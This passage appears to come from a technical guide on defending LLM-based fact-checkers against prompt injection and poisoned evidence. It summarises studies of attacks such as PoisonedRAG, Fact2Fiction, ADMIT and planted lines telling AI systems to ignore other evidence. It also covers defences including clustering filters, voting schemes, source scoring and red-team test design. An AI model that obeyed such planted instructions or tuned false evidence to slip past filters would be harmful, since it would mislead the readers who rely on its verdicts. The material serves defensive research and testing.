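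*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that the miss rates of three released detectors ranged from 1% to 97% across types of attack, and that the detectors classified the attacks they missed as safe with almost full confidence. An operator who sends an editor only the pages with borderline scores would therefore overlook most of these attacks.

Running the detector as a separate step also matters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave 15 models the same hostile pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the planted instruction during the task, it had flagged the same page when asked to classify it. Asking the judging model to watch for attacks while it works is therefore a poor substitute for removing the flagged text beforehand.

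The filter should preferably remove passages, not whole pages. SearchInject drops the whole page, which lets strangers sabotage pages they can write on. Someone could post an obvious command in the comments under an accurate news report about the Harwick bridge, and the filter would delete the report along with the comment.

### False alarms and base rates

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common hostile pages are, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean ones. If it scanned 1.2 billion pages of which 11,700 were hostile, roughly the totals in the study of planted instructions, it would produce

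0.99 × 11,700 ≈ 11,600 true alarms

and

0.005 × 1,199,988,300 ≈ 6,000,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 520 would be correct, although the detector is better than almost any in the tables.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem when they built *BrowseSafe++*. They started with about 1.09 million distinct pages that a browser agent had read and that either its classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. Three models then judged each page twice, and a page counted as a real injection if it received at least four of the six votes. Only 5.3% of the pages did. The first screening evidently produced mostly harmless pages, but the researchers had deliberately made it broad, so this result is not the false-alarm rate of a finished detector.

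A fact-checker does not read random pages, though, and hostile pages are far more common among the search results for a claim that someone is attacking. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds that a flagged page is hostile = odds before the alarm × (0.99 / 0.005).

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds by 198, whatever they were before.

| Where the page comes from | Odds before the alarm | Odds after the alarm | Share of alarms that are correct |
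|---|---|---|---|
| Random page from the web | 1 to 103,000 | 1 to 518 | 0.2% |
| Claims of which one in 100 is under attack, with one hostile page among its ten | 1 to 999 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| A claim under attack, with one hostile page among ten | 1 to 9 | 22 to 1 | 96% |

The last row assumes that an attack is under way, which the operator normally doesn't know. But attackers are more likely to target certain claims, such as those about a candidate shortly before an election or a company in a lawsuit. An operator can reasonably take an alarm about these claims seriously. The same alarm is more likely to be false for a routine claim, such as one about a footbridge.

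The detector's false-alarm rate still matters on a contested claim. Given BrowseSafe-Guard's results on Markdown, an alarm multiplies the odds that a page contains an injection by only about 13, and 59% of alarms on the attacked claim would be correct. Deleting every flagged page would therefore remove a good deal of genuine evidence. Losing a genuine page does little harm when nine similar pages remain, but it can change the verdict when only one or two sites cover the subject. In that case, sending the flagged page to an editor would be safer.

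### Statistical filters for fabricated evidence

Even a perfect instruction detector would let the false report of cracks through, and fact-checkers have few defences against such evidence. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 attacks and found matching defences for only 13. The survey also counted 13 attacks that manipulate evidence, of which two had a matching defence. One of those two attacks adds irrelevant but plausible articles, and the other removes details from genuine evidence, so neither defence was designed for an invented engineer's report. The survey predates some of the filters described below.

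*Perplexity.* This measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens)],

where n is the number of tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A filter can remove passages with unusually high values, which works against attacks that optimise a text for the retriever until it becomes gibberish. But a language model writes fluent prose, and its false passages have ordinary perplexity. He and colleagues found that the values for Fact2Fiction's passages overlapped heavily with those for clean evidence. Wu and colleagues found the same problem with ADMIT's passages, so perplexity failed against both of the main attacks on fact-checkers.

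*Lexical overlap.* Wu and colleagues tested whether several false passages about one claim share more wording than independent reports do, by counting the short word sequences that pairs of passages had in common. Hostile pairs often overlapped at least as much as clean pairs, but the measure did not reliably separate hostile passages from clean ones. The hostile passages probably resemble clean ones because the attack draws on credible sources to write them. A strict limit on overlap would also penalise honest repetition, such as two local papers quoting the same sentence from the council's notice.

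*Fake-news classifiers* are models trained to recognise false news from its text. Wu and colleagues tried one called FakeWatch, and it classified nearly all of ADMIT's passages as real. The passages imitate the tone of journalism and mix true statements with false ones. A classifier that reads only the text cannot check whether the events described took place, such as an engineer's visit to the Harwick footbridge.

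Clustering has worked better. The filter converts passages into embeddings, groups them by similarity and removes the group it flags as suspicious. He and colleagues used a method from a defence called TrustRAG to divide each set of retrieved passages into two groups. They removed tightly packed groups because an attacker who writes many passages for one claim tends to produce similar ones. The table shows the results at the 1% poisoning rate.

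| Attack and fact-checker | Verdicts reversed, before and after filtering | Any wrong verdict, before and after | Hostile share of retrieved evidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG on DEFAME | 33.5%, 10.0% | 47.6%, 35.3% | 65.6%, 13.4% |
| Fact2Fiction on DEFAME | 42.4%, 26.0% | 55.8%, 47.2% | 64.8%, 46.2% |
| PoisonedRAG on InFact | 35.8%, 13.9% | 53.6%, 29.6% | 24.7%, 8.9% |
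| Fact2Fiction on InFact | 46.0%, 26.6% | 65.3%, 47.5% | 25.4%, 21.4% |

This filter prevented about 40% of Fact2Fiction's reversals on each system, although He et al. describe current defences as ineffective against the attack. It worked much better against PoisonedRAG, probably because Fact2Fiction's passages address different sub-questions and so form looser groups.

On DEFAME, the filter was less successful than the drop in reversals suggests. The share of claims that received a wrong verdict other than a reversal rose from 14.1% to 25.3% under PoisonedRAG and from 13.4% to 21.2% under Fact2Fiction, so many claims ended with an undecided verdict instead of a reversed one. The filter may have removed genuine evidence along with the hostile passages, or the remaining hostile passages may have conflicted with the genuine ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

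### GLAD and the problem of the majority

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, propose a filter called GLAD that combines two signals. The first uses meaning. For each passage, the filter calculates the average similarity between its embedding and those of the other retrieved passages:

suspicion = 1 − average similarity to the other passages.

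GLAD, a filter by Qazi and colleagues, gives each of 20 retrieved passages two suspicion scores. The first is higher for passages that fit in less well with the others. Qazi and colleagues reason that a false passage should stand out this way because it has to resemble the claim to be retrieved but contradicts the genuine evidence. For the second score, GLAD sorts the passages into three groups by vocabulary, treats the largest as legitimate and gives higher scores to passages that are far from it or belong to a small group. It then scales both scores from 0 to 1, averages them and passes on the ten least suspicious passages.

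For the test, a language model wrote five false sentences for every training claim in two collections, RAWFC and LIAR-RAW. These sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence in RAWFC and 7.4% in LIAR-RAW. The table shows how many of the retrieved false sentences each filter removed. It also gives the F1 score on LIAR-RAW, which measures how well the fact-checker labeled the claims and has a maximum of 1. Each range covers the results with two retrievers.

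| Filter | False sentences removed, RAWFC | False sentences removed, LIAR-RAW | F1 score on LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | – | – | 0.266 to 0.271 |
| Attack, no filter | – | – | 0.133 to 0.140 |
| RAGDefender | 27% to 29% | 35% to 38% | 0.137 to 0.151 |
| TrustRAG | 68% to 72% | 54% to 55% | 0.201 to 0.226 |
| GLAD | 85% to 86% | 70% to 72% | 0.236 to 0.239 |

GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the false sentences and recovered roughly three-quarters of the lost performance on LIAR-RAW. RAGDefender removed only 27% to 38% of the false sentences, which were written in fluent prose. Its developers had reported a detection accuracy of 94%, but against attacks that produced less natural text.

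GLAD's 70% detection rate should be compared with a baseline of about 50%, because the filter always discards half of the 20 passages and choosing at random would remove about half of the false ones. GLAD clearly does better than that, but its detection rate is less impressive than it first appears.

The more serious limitation is that Qazi and colleagues added the false sentences only to the evidence used to train the fact-checker. At test time, it retrieved evidence from a clean collection. The experiment therefore shows how well GLAD protects a small model from false evidence during training, but not how well it would protect a fact-checker that retrieves a hostile page about Harwick while judging the claim. Qazi and colleagues also used only one model to write the false sentences, and that model did not adapt them to the filter.

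There is a further reason to doubt that the results would carry over. GLAD treats passages that agree with the majority as trustworthy, but an attack can make false passages the majority. Suppose the fact-checker retrieves five passages for the sub-question about inspections, four of them hostile. If the hostile passages have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.7 to the genuine inspection summary, the suspicion score from GLAD's first signal is

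1 − (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.15

for each hostile passage and 0.30 for the inspection summary. The filter would remove the genuine passage first.

The clustering filter in the experiment by He and colleagues would instead tend to remove the four similar passages, but it could also remove several accurate reports based on the same council notice. The two filters rest on conflicting assumptions about what agreement means. The two studies that tested TrustRAG also implemented it differently. Qazi and colleagues removed the smaller group, while He and colleagues removed the denser one. Similarity alone is not enough to determine whether passages agree because they are true, share a source or were all written by one attacker.

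### Signs that a filter is failing

The clearest risk is that a filter will remove genuine evidence that appears in only a few passages. In the Harwick evidence set, most of the refuting passages discuss repainting, but the inspection summary uses different words, so GLAD's word-based signal could mark this summary, the most useful passage, as an outlier. Qazi and colleagues found that this signal did harm when used alone, because it removed genuine evidence more readily than false evidence. On RAWFC with one of the retrievers, it reduced the F1 score under attack from 0.533 to 0.485. In one of the four set-ups, the fact-checker also did slightly worse with RAGDefender than with no filter.

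To find such losses, an operator can log every removed passage and have an editor read a sample. The log should include the site each passage came from because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a filter might repeatedly remove pages from one publisher while its overall false-alarm rate stays low. If that publisher were the Harwick council, the filter would impair the checking of every claim about the town.

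A rise in undecided verdicts on unattacked claims is another warning, because it means the filter is removing evidence the fact-checker needs. The operator can check for this by running the same claims with and without the filter and comparing how often the fact-checker returns Not Enough Evidence or Conflicting Evidence. When reversals fall on attacked claims, wrong verdicts of every kind should fall by a similar amount, but they did not in the results for DEFAME.

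A filter can detect hostile text well without restoring accuracy. On RAWFC with one retriever, GLAD removed 86% of the false sentences and TrustRAG removed 72%, but both produced an F1 score of 0.563. GLAD's first signal alone removed 78%, more than TrustRAG, but scored 0.551. These differences in score are small compared with the variation between runs, but they show that removing more hostile text does not necessarily improve the verdicts. The hostile text that remains may be the most persuasive, or the filter may have discarded evidence that would have contradicted it.

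## Comparing sources and limiting what one page can change

Some hostile text, especially fabricated evidence, will get past any cleaning step or filter, so an operator can also limit how far any single page can move the verdict. The most direct way is to have the model judge each passage separately and then count the results.

### One passage, one vote

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into groups of one or more, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers.

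Suppose the Harwick blog contains a line telling AI systems to disregard the council's pages. RobustRAG gives the model the blog without those pages, so the line can affect only the answer drawn from the blog. A report of cracks also counts only once, however long and confident it is.

Labels are easy to combine by majority vote. Six of the ten Harwick passages refute the claim, two support it and two are silent, so Refuted wins by 6 to 2. Let R be the number of refuting passages and S the number of supporting ones. If each of h hostile pages displaces a refuting passage, Refuted still wins as long as

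R − h > S + h.

For Harwick, h must therefore be less than 2. One hostile page leaves the vote at 5 to 3, and two produce a tie at 4 to 4. If hostile pages are added without displacing anything, the condition is R > S + h, and the verdict holds against three hostile pages, by 6 to 5. The real limit often lies between these two cases, because a hostile page may displace the bus company's notice instead of a useful passage.

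The count assumes that the model classifies all six passages as refuting the claim, but five of them are mainly about repainting. Given only the contractor's page, a strict model might answer that repainting doesn't rule out cracks. If three of the six passages produced no vote for this reason, the vote would be 3 to 2, and one added page would tie it. A model that reads all the passages together can combine such clues. Reading passages in larger groups restores some of this ability but leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of two give five votes, and one hostile passage can spoil a fifth of them.

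Answers in free text are harder to combine than labels, because two answers can have the same meaning in different words. RobustRAG has two methods for this. In one, a program extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and gives the model only the frequent keywords, not the passages. In the other, the program adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token for each separate input. No probability can exceed 1, so one hostile passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. If the leading token is not far enough ahead, the program can use the token the model would choose with no evidence.

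A fact-checker that chooses its label by vote also has to write a justification. If it puts all the passages back into one input for this step, a hostile page can still influence the text. It is safer to write the justification only from the passages counted as votes for the winning label.

RobustRAG is attractive mainly because it can give a guarantee for some questions. If the winning answer's lead among the remaining honest passages is larger than the number of hostile passages, no wording in the hostile passages can change the result, even if the attacker knows the defence. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer from RobustRAG for 38% of the questions, and the ordinary system had no guarantees. These tests mainly assumed one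 hostile passage among ten. Xiang and colleagues also report that RobustRAG reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and planted instructions from over 90% to about 10%. They used small or old models, such as Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but the guarantee for a vote is arithmetic and doesn't depend on how well a model resists manipulation.

### When hostile passages outnumber honest ones

RobustRAG can work only if benign passages that help answer the question outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues point out that otherwise even a person could not answer correctly from the passages alone. They expect few malicious pages in web search results, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results.

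The assumption that most retrieved passages are honest has already failed in a stored collection. When He and colleagues attacked DEFAME, hostile passages made up 64.8% of what it retrieved. In an evidence set of ten, that would be six or seven passages, so the honest ones would lose a majority vote even if all of them were useful. Getting that many hostile passages into a search engine's results would be harder, but in a data void a single false page can be the majority.

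Wu and colleagues tested several ways of combining passages as defences against ADMIT, their own attack, which is refined by testing it against genuine counter-evidence. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that the attack reversed.

| Claims | No defence | Vote by passage | Vote by group | Most confident group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (FEVER) | 63 | 93 | 54 | 33 |
| Health (HealthVer) | 59 | 78 | 43 | 47 |
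| Science (SciFact) | 82 | 98 | 52 | 62 |
| Climate (Climate-FEVER) | 67 | 87 | 48 | 43 |

Voting by passage made the attack more successful on all four kinds of claim. The rates without a defence match those for GPT-4o with five hostile passages among ten, so hostile passages probably made up half of the evidence. Some of the genuine passages must have been unclear or failed to address the claim, which would give the attacker a majority. A vote also gives strong evidence no extra weight, so the Harwick inspection summary counts no more than the blog.

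Grouping similar passages before the decision worked better. In the fourth column, a program sorts the passages into three groups by their embeddings, the model labels each group, and the majority label becomes the verdict. Five similar false passages may then count as one vote. In the last column, the model first writes down what it already knows about the claim. The program groups this text with the retrieved passages and uses the answer from the group with the highest confidence. On average, the first method reduced reversals from 68% to 49%, and the second reduced them to 46%.

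Almost half of the attacks therefore still succeeded, even though the attacker had not adapted to the grouping. An attacker who did adapt could write passages on different aspects of the claim so that they fell into separate groups. Grouping can also make honest evidence count for less, since the five Harwick passages about repainting could end up sharing a single vote. The model's own knowledge would not help with an obscure footbridge.

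In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) try to keep the benefit of separate answers while losing less information. Three of them also worked on RobustRAG, which they criticise for limited performance when there is no attack. That criticism doesn't fit well with RobustRAG's 71% on RealtimeQA, but they also mention complex tasks, where counting keywords probably loses more information.

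Their method first generates a separate answer from each passage. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the main model reads that set together. If two sets are equally large, the program chooses the one with higher-ranked passages.

When the separate answers are verdict labels, this is close to a majority vote. Passages that give no verdict normally stay in the set because they don't contradict any others, and the highest-ranked passage that gives one breaks a tie. If two hostile pages brought the Harwick vote to 4 to 4, the result would depend on whether one of them ranked above the highest-ranked honest passage that refutes the claim.

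With a perfect contradiction detector, the method would keep exactly the honest passages whenever fewer than half were hostile. For an imperfect detector, the guarantee covers sets in which at most a fifth are hostile, and it applies only when the number of passages is large enough. It also limits how often the detector may report a false contradiction between two honest answers. The limit is below

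1 / (2m),

where m is the number of honest passages. That is 6.25% for eight honest passages and 0.6% for 80, so the requirement gets stricter as the set grows. The detector that Shen and colleagues use labels about 91% of ordinary test pairs correctly and 70.2% of deliberately difficult ones. These figures include other kinds of error, but they leave some doubt that a real system would meet the limit.

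Fact-checking poses another difficulty for this guarantee because honest sources disagree. The resident who saw lines in the old paint was honest but mistaken, and so was the blogger who repeated the post. A method that treats the largest consistent set of sources as honest will also discard honest sources in the minority, which are sometimes right.

The two teams also disagree about search rank. Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank or dates, because attackers can influence both. The better choice probably depends on how much has been published about the subject of the claim. An attacker has to outrank many established pages on a widely covered subject, but may face no competition in a data void, where little has been published.

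### Judging where a page comes from

Rank is at best a rough guide to reliability, and an operator can also assess the publisher directly. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a retriever that does this before the model reads anything, by multiplying each passage's relevance by a score for its source. With invented numbers, a hostile page with a relevance of 0.9 and a source score of 0.4 gets 0.36, while the council's notice, with a relevance of 0.7 and a source score of 0.9, gets 0.63 and ranks above it. The paper tests this against injected passages only under what it calls specific and bounded conditions, so the evidence is early.

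Some researchers have trained classifiers to score publishers by the style of their text, but attackers can imitate the style of a reliable publisher. Schlichtkrull prefers evidence about the publisher, such as a history of corrections or false reports. In earlier work, he showed that a program can collect such evidence and supply it to a model through a second round of retrieval.

A source's good record on one subject may be weak evidence of its reliability on another. The Harwick council is probably the best source for what work it ordered. But if the claim were that the council had hidden an engineer's warning, the council would have an interest in the answer, and the inspector's own report would deserve more weight. A single score for each website can't reflect this difference, so the model also needs information about how the source is connected to the claim.

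Several pages may also depend on one origin. The Harwick blog repeats the forum post, which leaves one independent source for the claim. The two local news reports may likewise rest on the council's notice, and the minutes also come from the council. Counting origins instead of pages might change the tally from 6–2 to 3–1, with the council, the contractor and the inspector on one side and the resident who posted on the forum on the other.

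Counting pages with a common origin as one vote can help an attacker. Reporters usually name their source, so the program can merge their pages, while an attacker hides the common origin of several false pages. If merging reduces a vote of 6 to 2 to one of 3 to 1, an attacker can tie it by adding two unmerged pages instead of four. An operator who counts origins should therefore give unfamiliar sites less than a full vote. If each counted for a fifth of a vote, an attacker would need ten new sites to match two full votes.

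Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, offer a practical way to record these connections. They built a test set of 638 claims and linked 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers. Their program merges documents that share an address and, where it can, treats different names for one publisher as the same source. This would expose one organisation publishing under several names, but probably not an attacker who had registered several unrelated domains. The program that collected their evidence is also instructed to avoid retellings of one source and to look for counter-evidence when everything it has found supports the same conclusion.

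Dates can reveal a campaign even when the sites' names and addresses don't. Three sites that first reported cracks on the same afternoon, months after the closure, deserve suspicion even if they appear unrelated. A page's owner controls the date printed on it, but the date when an archive or the operator's own crawler first recorded the page is harder to fake. The owner could still add a sentence to an old page, which comparing the current text with an earlier copy would show.

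All these measures favour established institutions. A resident with a genuine photograph of a crack would start with a low score and no track record. Schlichtkrull warns that automated judgements of credibility may reproduce existing prejudice, and cites a study in which journalists found claims from male sources more credible. A low score is therefore a better reason to look for confirmation than to delete the page.

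### How models respond to a warning

Schlichtkrull tested whether models use information about a source. He created 60 scenarios, ten each in charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, a search had returned a misleading document, and the model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for a user. Nineteen models made this decision with no added information, with a sentence that refuted the document, with a critical description of its source, and with both.

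| Information supplied | Misleading documents passed on, lowest to highest model | Average of 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% to 98.3% | 88% |
| Fact-check | 3.3% to 76.7% | 39% |
| Source warning | 0% to 50% | 15% |
| Both | 0% to 31.7% | 5% |

The source warning was more effective than the fact-check for every model, possibly because a model can treat a refutation as one side of a dispute and include both sides, while a warning gives it a reason to leave the document out. Larger models were not consistently better. With a fact-check alone, the smallest Llama model relayed 3.3% of the documents and the largest relayed 20%. Claude Sonnet 4, the most careful model without a warning or fact-check, relayed none of the ten healthcare documents but all ten about charities. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more careful.

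The experiment provides little evidence about the harm warnings might do, because Schlichtkrull reports results only for misleading documents, so a model that rejected every document would score 0%. He also wrote the fact-checks and warnings for the test, so they were always correct and addressed the right document. The results therefore show how models use good warnings, which a deployed system would first have to find.

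Any real fact-check or warning needs a source, which an attacker may also control. Schlichtkrull accepts this and adds that the best automated fact-checkers judge only about 60% to 65% of real claims correctly. Adding a second fact-checker to protect the first might just create another target.

Still, an attacker who has to corrupt two separate sets of evidence faces a harder task. If the attacker had a 40% chance of corrupting the evidence about the bridge and a 20% chance of corrupting the evidence about the source, and the two were independent, both attacks would succeed 8% of the time. Running both checks through the same search engine would weaken that independence. An operator can also prepare source assessments in advance, since a publisher's record changes slowly, and have people review them. Pages that appear after the claim then can't alter those assessments. For the claim itself,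 Schlichtkrull recommends searching existing fact-checks from known organisations, because misleading claims often recur. These fact-checks are hard to corrupt, but they won't cover a new local claim such as the one about Harwick.

These answers don't remove the danger of false warnings. If a short warning can make models drop most misleading documents, a false one might make them drop accurate ones. An attacker could leave the Harwick evidence alone and publish pages claiming that the council has a history of concealing defects. A fact-checker that searches the open web for source assessments could then discard the closure notice. None of the experiments described here tested this attack, but the risk is a strong argument for taking source assessments only from a prepared and reviewed collection.

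### Separating reading from deciding

A fact-checker can also keep hostile text away from the model that chooses the verdict. One model reads each page and fills in a form, and a second model or an ordinary program decides from the forms. For each Harwick page, the form might contain

stance: supports, refutes or silent

date: year, month, day

quotation: an exact sentence from the page.

A program checks that the date is valid and that the quotation appears in the stored page. A planted instruction may still cause the reading model to enter the wrong stance, but it can't add a fourth option or pass the deciding model a command to ignore the other forms. If the form contained only the stance, the deciding model would receive one of three values from each page.

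The quotation is less secure because a page could contain an instruction for AI systems to return Supported, and the reading model could pass it to the deciding model by quoting it exactly. An operator can avoid this by having a program count stances and dates, and by using quotations only in the published justification. However, the program then can't give a detailed inspection more weight than a vague rumour.

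CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), applies a similar separation to agents that take actions. One model writes a plan as a small program, using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads outside text and returns values for the plan to use. The software tracks where each value came from and blocks actions that break the operator's rules. If an email contains an instruction to send money, that instruction can't become a step in the plan, because the planning model never reads the email.

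This protection works because web pages have no legitimate role in choosing an agent's actions, but they do have one in a fact-checker's verdict. When a page reports that an engineer found cracks, the reading model correctly enters "supports", the quotation is exact, and every value goes where the plan specifies. Schlichtkrull, citing Debenedetti and colleagues, likewise notes that such defences do not cover attacks that have no effect on the flow of data.

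Wang and colleagues' benchmark is the closest available test of this difference. For each of the 638 claims, a method receives three documents, and the researchers replace none, one, two or all three with hostile versions. In one attack, they plant an instruction to ignore other evidence, and in another they alter facts in a genuine document, such as names, dates or quantities. The correct answer is one of six labels, ranging from true to false, with an extra label for uncertain claims.

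The methods differ in how they use the documents. Direct makes one judgement from all of them. RAFTS builds an argument for the claim and one against it before judging. SAFE splits the claim into single facts and checks each. STEEL assesses the evidence in stages and makes the final decision without the raw documents. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct labels with GPT-5.4, for one, two and three hostile documents.

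| Method | No hostile documents | Planted instructions (1, 2, 3) | Altered facts (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50.2 | 40.9, 7.5, 1.9 | 38.7, 33.2, 18.2 |
| RAFTS | 51.7 | 22.3, 17.1, 14.6 | 9.2, 7.1, 9.1 |
| SAFE | 49.2 | 27.1, 13.2, 2.8 | 16.8, 11.0, 4.4 |
| STEEL | 53.9 | 52.5, 53.3, 42.8 | 32.9, 17.1, 6.3 |

When two of the three documents contained instructions, STEEL lost almost nothing, while Direct fell to 7.5%. With altered facts, STEEL did worse than Direct at every level. The pattern was similar on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the other model tested, although STEEL fell further there, to 29.2%, when all three documents contained instructions. STEEL also checks for text that resembles instructions and withholds uncertain evidence, so separation may explain only part of its advantage. The results are still consistent with the reasoning about CaMeL, since a design that resists commands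 gave no special protection against false facts.

Accuracy fell even when most of the documents were genuine. With one altered document among three, the average over the four methods fell from 51% to 24% on GPT-5.4 and from 50% to 32% on DeepSeek. None of these methods takes a simple vote, so the result applies to models that weigh the documents themselves. Exact accuracy can overstate the damage because it counts a move from "false" to "mostly false" as an error. On a score that gives credit for near misses, RAFTS with GPT-5.4 fell from 82.5 to 61.4, while its exact accuracy fell from 51.7% to 9.2%. One likely explanation is that RAFTS builds a case for each side, which gives a single false document equal standing and pushes verdicts towards the middle.

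Altered documents were the most damaging attack on average, ahead of newly written false ones. They keep the original's style and apparent publisher, so checking the publisher's name would not expose them. Fetching the document again from the publisher's own address would reveal the changes, unless the attacker had also altered the copy there.

More elaborate methods also used more tokens. On clean evidence with DeepSeek, Direct used about 2,000 tokens per correct answer, STEEL 2,900, RAFTS 4,300 and SAFE 8,400. Wang and colleagues ran each set-up once, so chance could explain differences of two or three points, though not the large gaps in the table.

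### Undecided verdicts and human review

If hostile evidence can defeat every way of combining sources, a fact-checker sometimes has to decline to give a definite verdict. Models seldom do this unprompted, so an operator needs an explicit rule for when to do so. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests on 100 general claims, hostile passages reversed between 43 and 81 verdicts, depending on the number of passages, while only 4 to 10 verdicts became Not Enough Evidence.

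One such rule requires a minimum lead in the vote. This makes it harder for hostile pages to reverse a verdict but easier for them to block one. The next table shows both effects for Harwick, assuming that each hostile page displaces a refuting one.

| Minimum lead for a definite verdict | Hostile pages needed to block Refuted | Hostile pages needed to obtain Supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 2 | 3 |
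| 3 votes | 1 | 4 |
| 5 votes | None, already undecided | 5 |

With a minimum lead of three, one hostile page cannot reverse a verdict, since it changes the lead by at most two. But one page is enough to stop the fact-checker from refuting a claim, which would suit an attacker who only wants to prevent a correction. The stricter rule makes sense where a false verdict would do more harm than a missing one, as with medical advice. It is a poor choice for a rumour that will keep spreading until someone denies it.

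A verdict can win the vote by a wide margin and still depend on one origin. The operator can test for this by removing each source in turn and judging the claim again. If the Harwick verdict changed when the program removed the council's pages, an editor should review the claim before publication. Claims in a data void will often fail this test, and Wu and colleagues' attack worked best on such claims.

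The two undecided labels call for different responses. Not Enough Evidence suits a claim that none of the passages address, and the fact-checker can search again the next day. Conflicting Evidence may be a sign of an attack, especially when long-established sources agree and recently created ones contradict them. Publishing that label automatically would give the attacker part of what they wanted. It is better to send the claim to a person, or at least to state in the justification which sources disagree and how old they are.

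An attacker can also produce an undecided verdict without contradicting anything, by filling the search results with irrelevant pages or pushing the useful ones out in some other way. Wei and colleagues searched the research on misinformation for defences against documents that suppress relevant evidence and found none. Neither voting nor source scores can restore a passage the retriever never returned. Keeping copies of important pages from earlier searches would help with claims the fact-checker has seen before.

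Attackers can also exploit the limited capacity of human review. Suppose editors can review 40 claims a day and normally receive 30. Under the stricter rule, an attacker could send 20 other claims to review by planting one page against each, and the queue would grow by ten claims on the first day. The claim the attacker cares about might then wait until the rumour had already caused harm. Editors can reduce this risk by ordering the queue by potential harm instead of time of arrival, as human fact-checkers already do.

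Reviewers can also defer too readily to the program. Schlichtkrull cites research showing that people rely too much on AI decisions, and that explanations reduce this only when they are easy to understand. For the Harwick claim, a useful review page would show the inspection summary beside the report of cracks, with each page's publisher, the date it first appeared, and any shared origin. Wei and colleagues list auditable human involvement as an open problem, so an operator will have to measure how often reviewers catch a planted page.

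## Testing a fact-checker against hostile pages

Published attack rates don't transfer directly from one fact-checker to another, because they depend on the model, the search tool, the claims and the attacker. An operator has to test the complete system they plan to deploy and compare its verdicts with and without hostile pages.

### The test in order

The operator should first write down what the simulated attacker wants and what access the attacker has, because someone who defines success only after seeing the results can make almost any system look safe. For the Harwick claim, the attacker might want a verdict of Supported, or any verdict except Refuted. Access includes how many pages the attacker can place, where they rank in the search results, and whether the attacker has read an earlier justification or knows the defences.

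The test claims should resemble those that people submit to the service. They should include both false claims and true ones, which an attacker would try to discredit. Some should rest on only one or two sources, and some should be too recent for the model to know about. Editors need to agree on the correct verdict for each claim before the test begins.

The fact-checker then judges every claim several times on clean evidence, while a program saves the queries, pages, passages, verdicts and justifications.

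Next, the tester copies the stored collection and adds the hostile pages to the copy. Testers should never publish such pages on the live web, where ordinary readers and other fact-checkers could find them and copies may survive deletion. An operator who depends on live search can have a program intercept the results and add the hostile page before the model receives them, as Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) did in *SafeSearch*. In both cases, the hostile text should enter as a complete web page and go through the usual extraction, cleaning and splitting, because a ready-made passage would skip some of the defences under test.

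The fact-checker judges every claim again, several times, with the same settings it will have in service. The tester then scores three things separately:

- *Retrieval.* Did a hostile passage enter the evidence set, and for which sub-questions?
- *Verdict.* Did the label change, and to what?
- *Justification.* Do the written reasons cite the hostile page or repeat its false statement?

Scoring the evidence and the verdicts separately shows which stage a defence improves. A better filter should lower the share of claims with a hostile passage in their evidence, and a more resistant model should lower the share of those claims whose verdict changes. The people who score justifications should not know which runs contained hostile pages. A correct verdict of Refuted still counts as a failure if its justification mentions a detail planted by a hostile page, such as "the cracks an engineer found".

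### Controls for ordinary error

Some verdicts change without an attack, so a test needs control conditions with the same claims. For Harwick, the tester could use these four.

| Condition | Page added to the Harwick evidence | What can change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rerun | None | Variation between runs |
| Irrelevant page | A page about the town's market | The above, and the loss of a displaced passage |
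| Ordinary misleading page | A second resident's mistaken post about lines in the paint | The above, and honest error on the web |
| Hostile page | A false report that an engineer found cracks | The above, and the attacker's work |

Suppose the verdict changes for 3 claims in 100 on a clean rerun, 4 with an irrelevant page, 12 with an ordinary misleading page and 40 with a hostile page. The attacker's work then accounts for about 28 of the 40 changes. The other 12 still matter to readers, but ordinary misleading pages would cause about as many without any attack. The added pages should have similar lengths and ranks in every condition, or the comparison will partly measure the effects of length and rank.

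The RAGuard dataset, which Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, can supply the ordinary misleading pages. It contains 2,648 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and 16,331 documents from Reddit discussions. About 11% of the documents are misleading, 16% are helpful and the rest are irrelevant. The misleading ones distort facts by omission, bias or selective framing, and nobody wrote them for the experiment. Every retrieval system they tested judged the claims less accurately with these documents than its model did without any.

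Zeng and colleagues labelled documents by how they affected a language model's answers in a simulated fact-checking exam. The documents labelled misleading had therefore already misled a model, and a random selection of Reddit posts would probably be less misleading. An operator who uses the dataset as a control should have editors read a sample.

### Frozen collections and live search

With a frozen collection of pages, every version of the fact-checker gets the same evidence, so a different verdict must come from the system or from random variation. Wang and colleagues also store each hostile document and reuse it for every method they compare. If the tester wrote new hostile pages for each method, one method might be tested on weaker pages than another.

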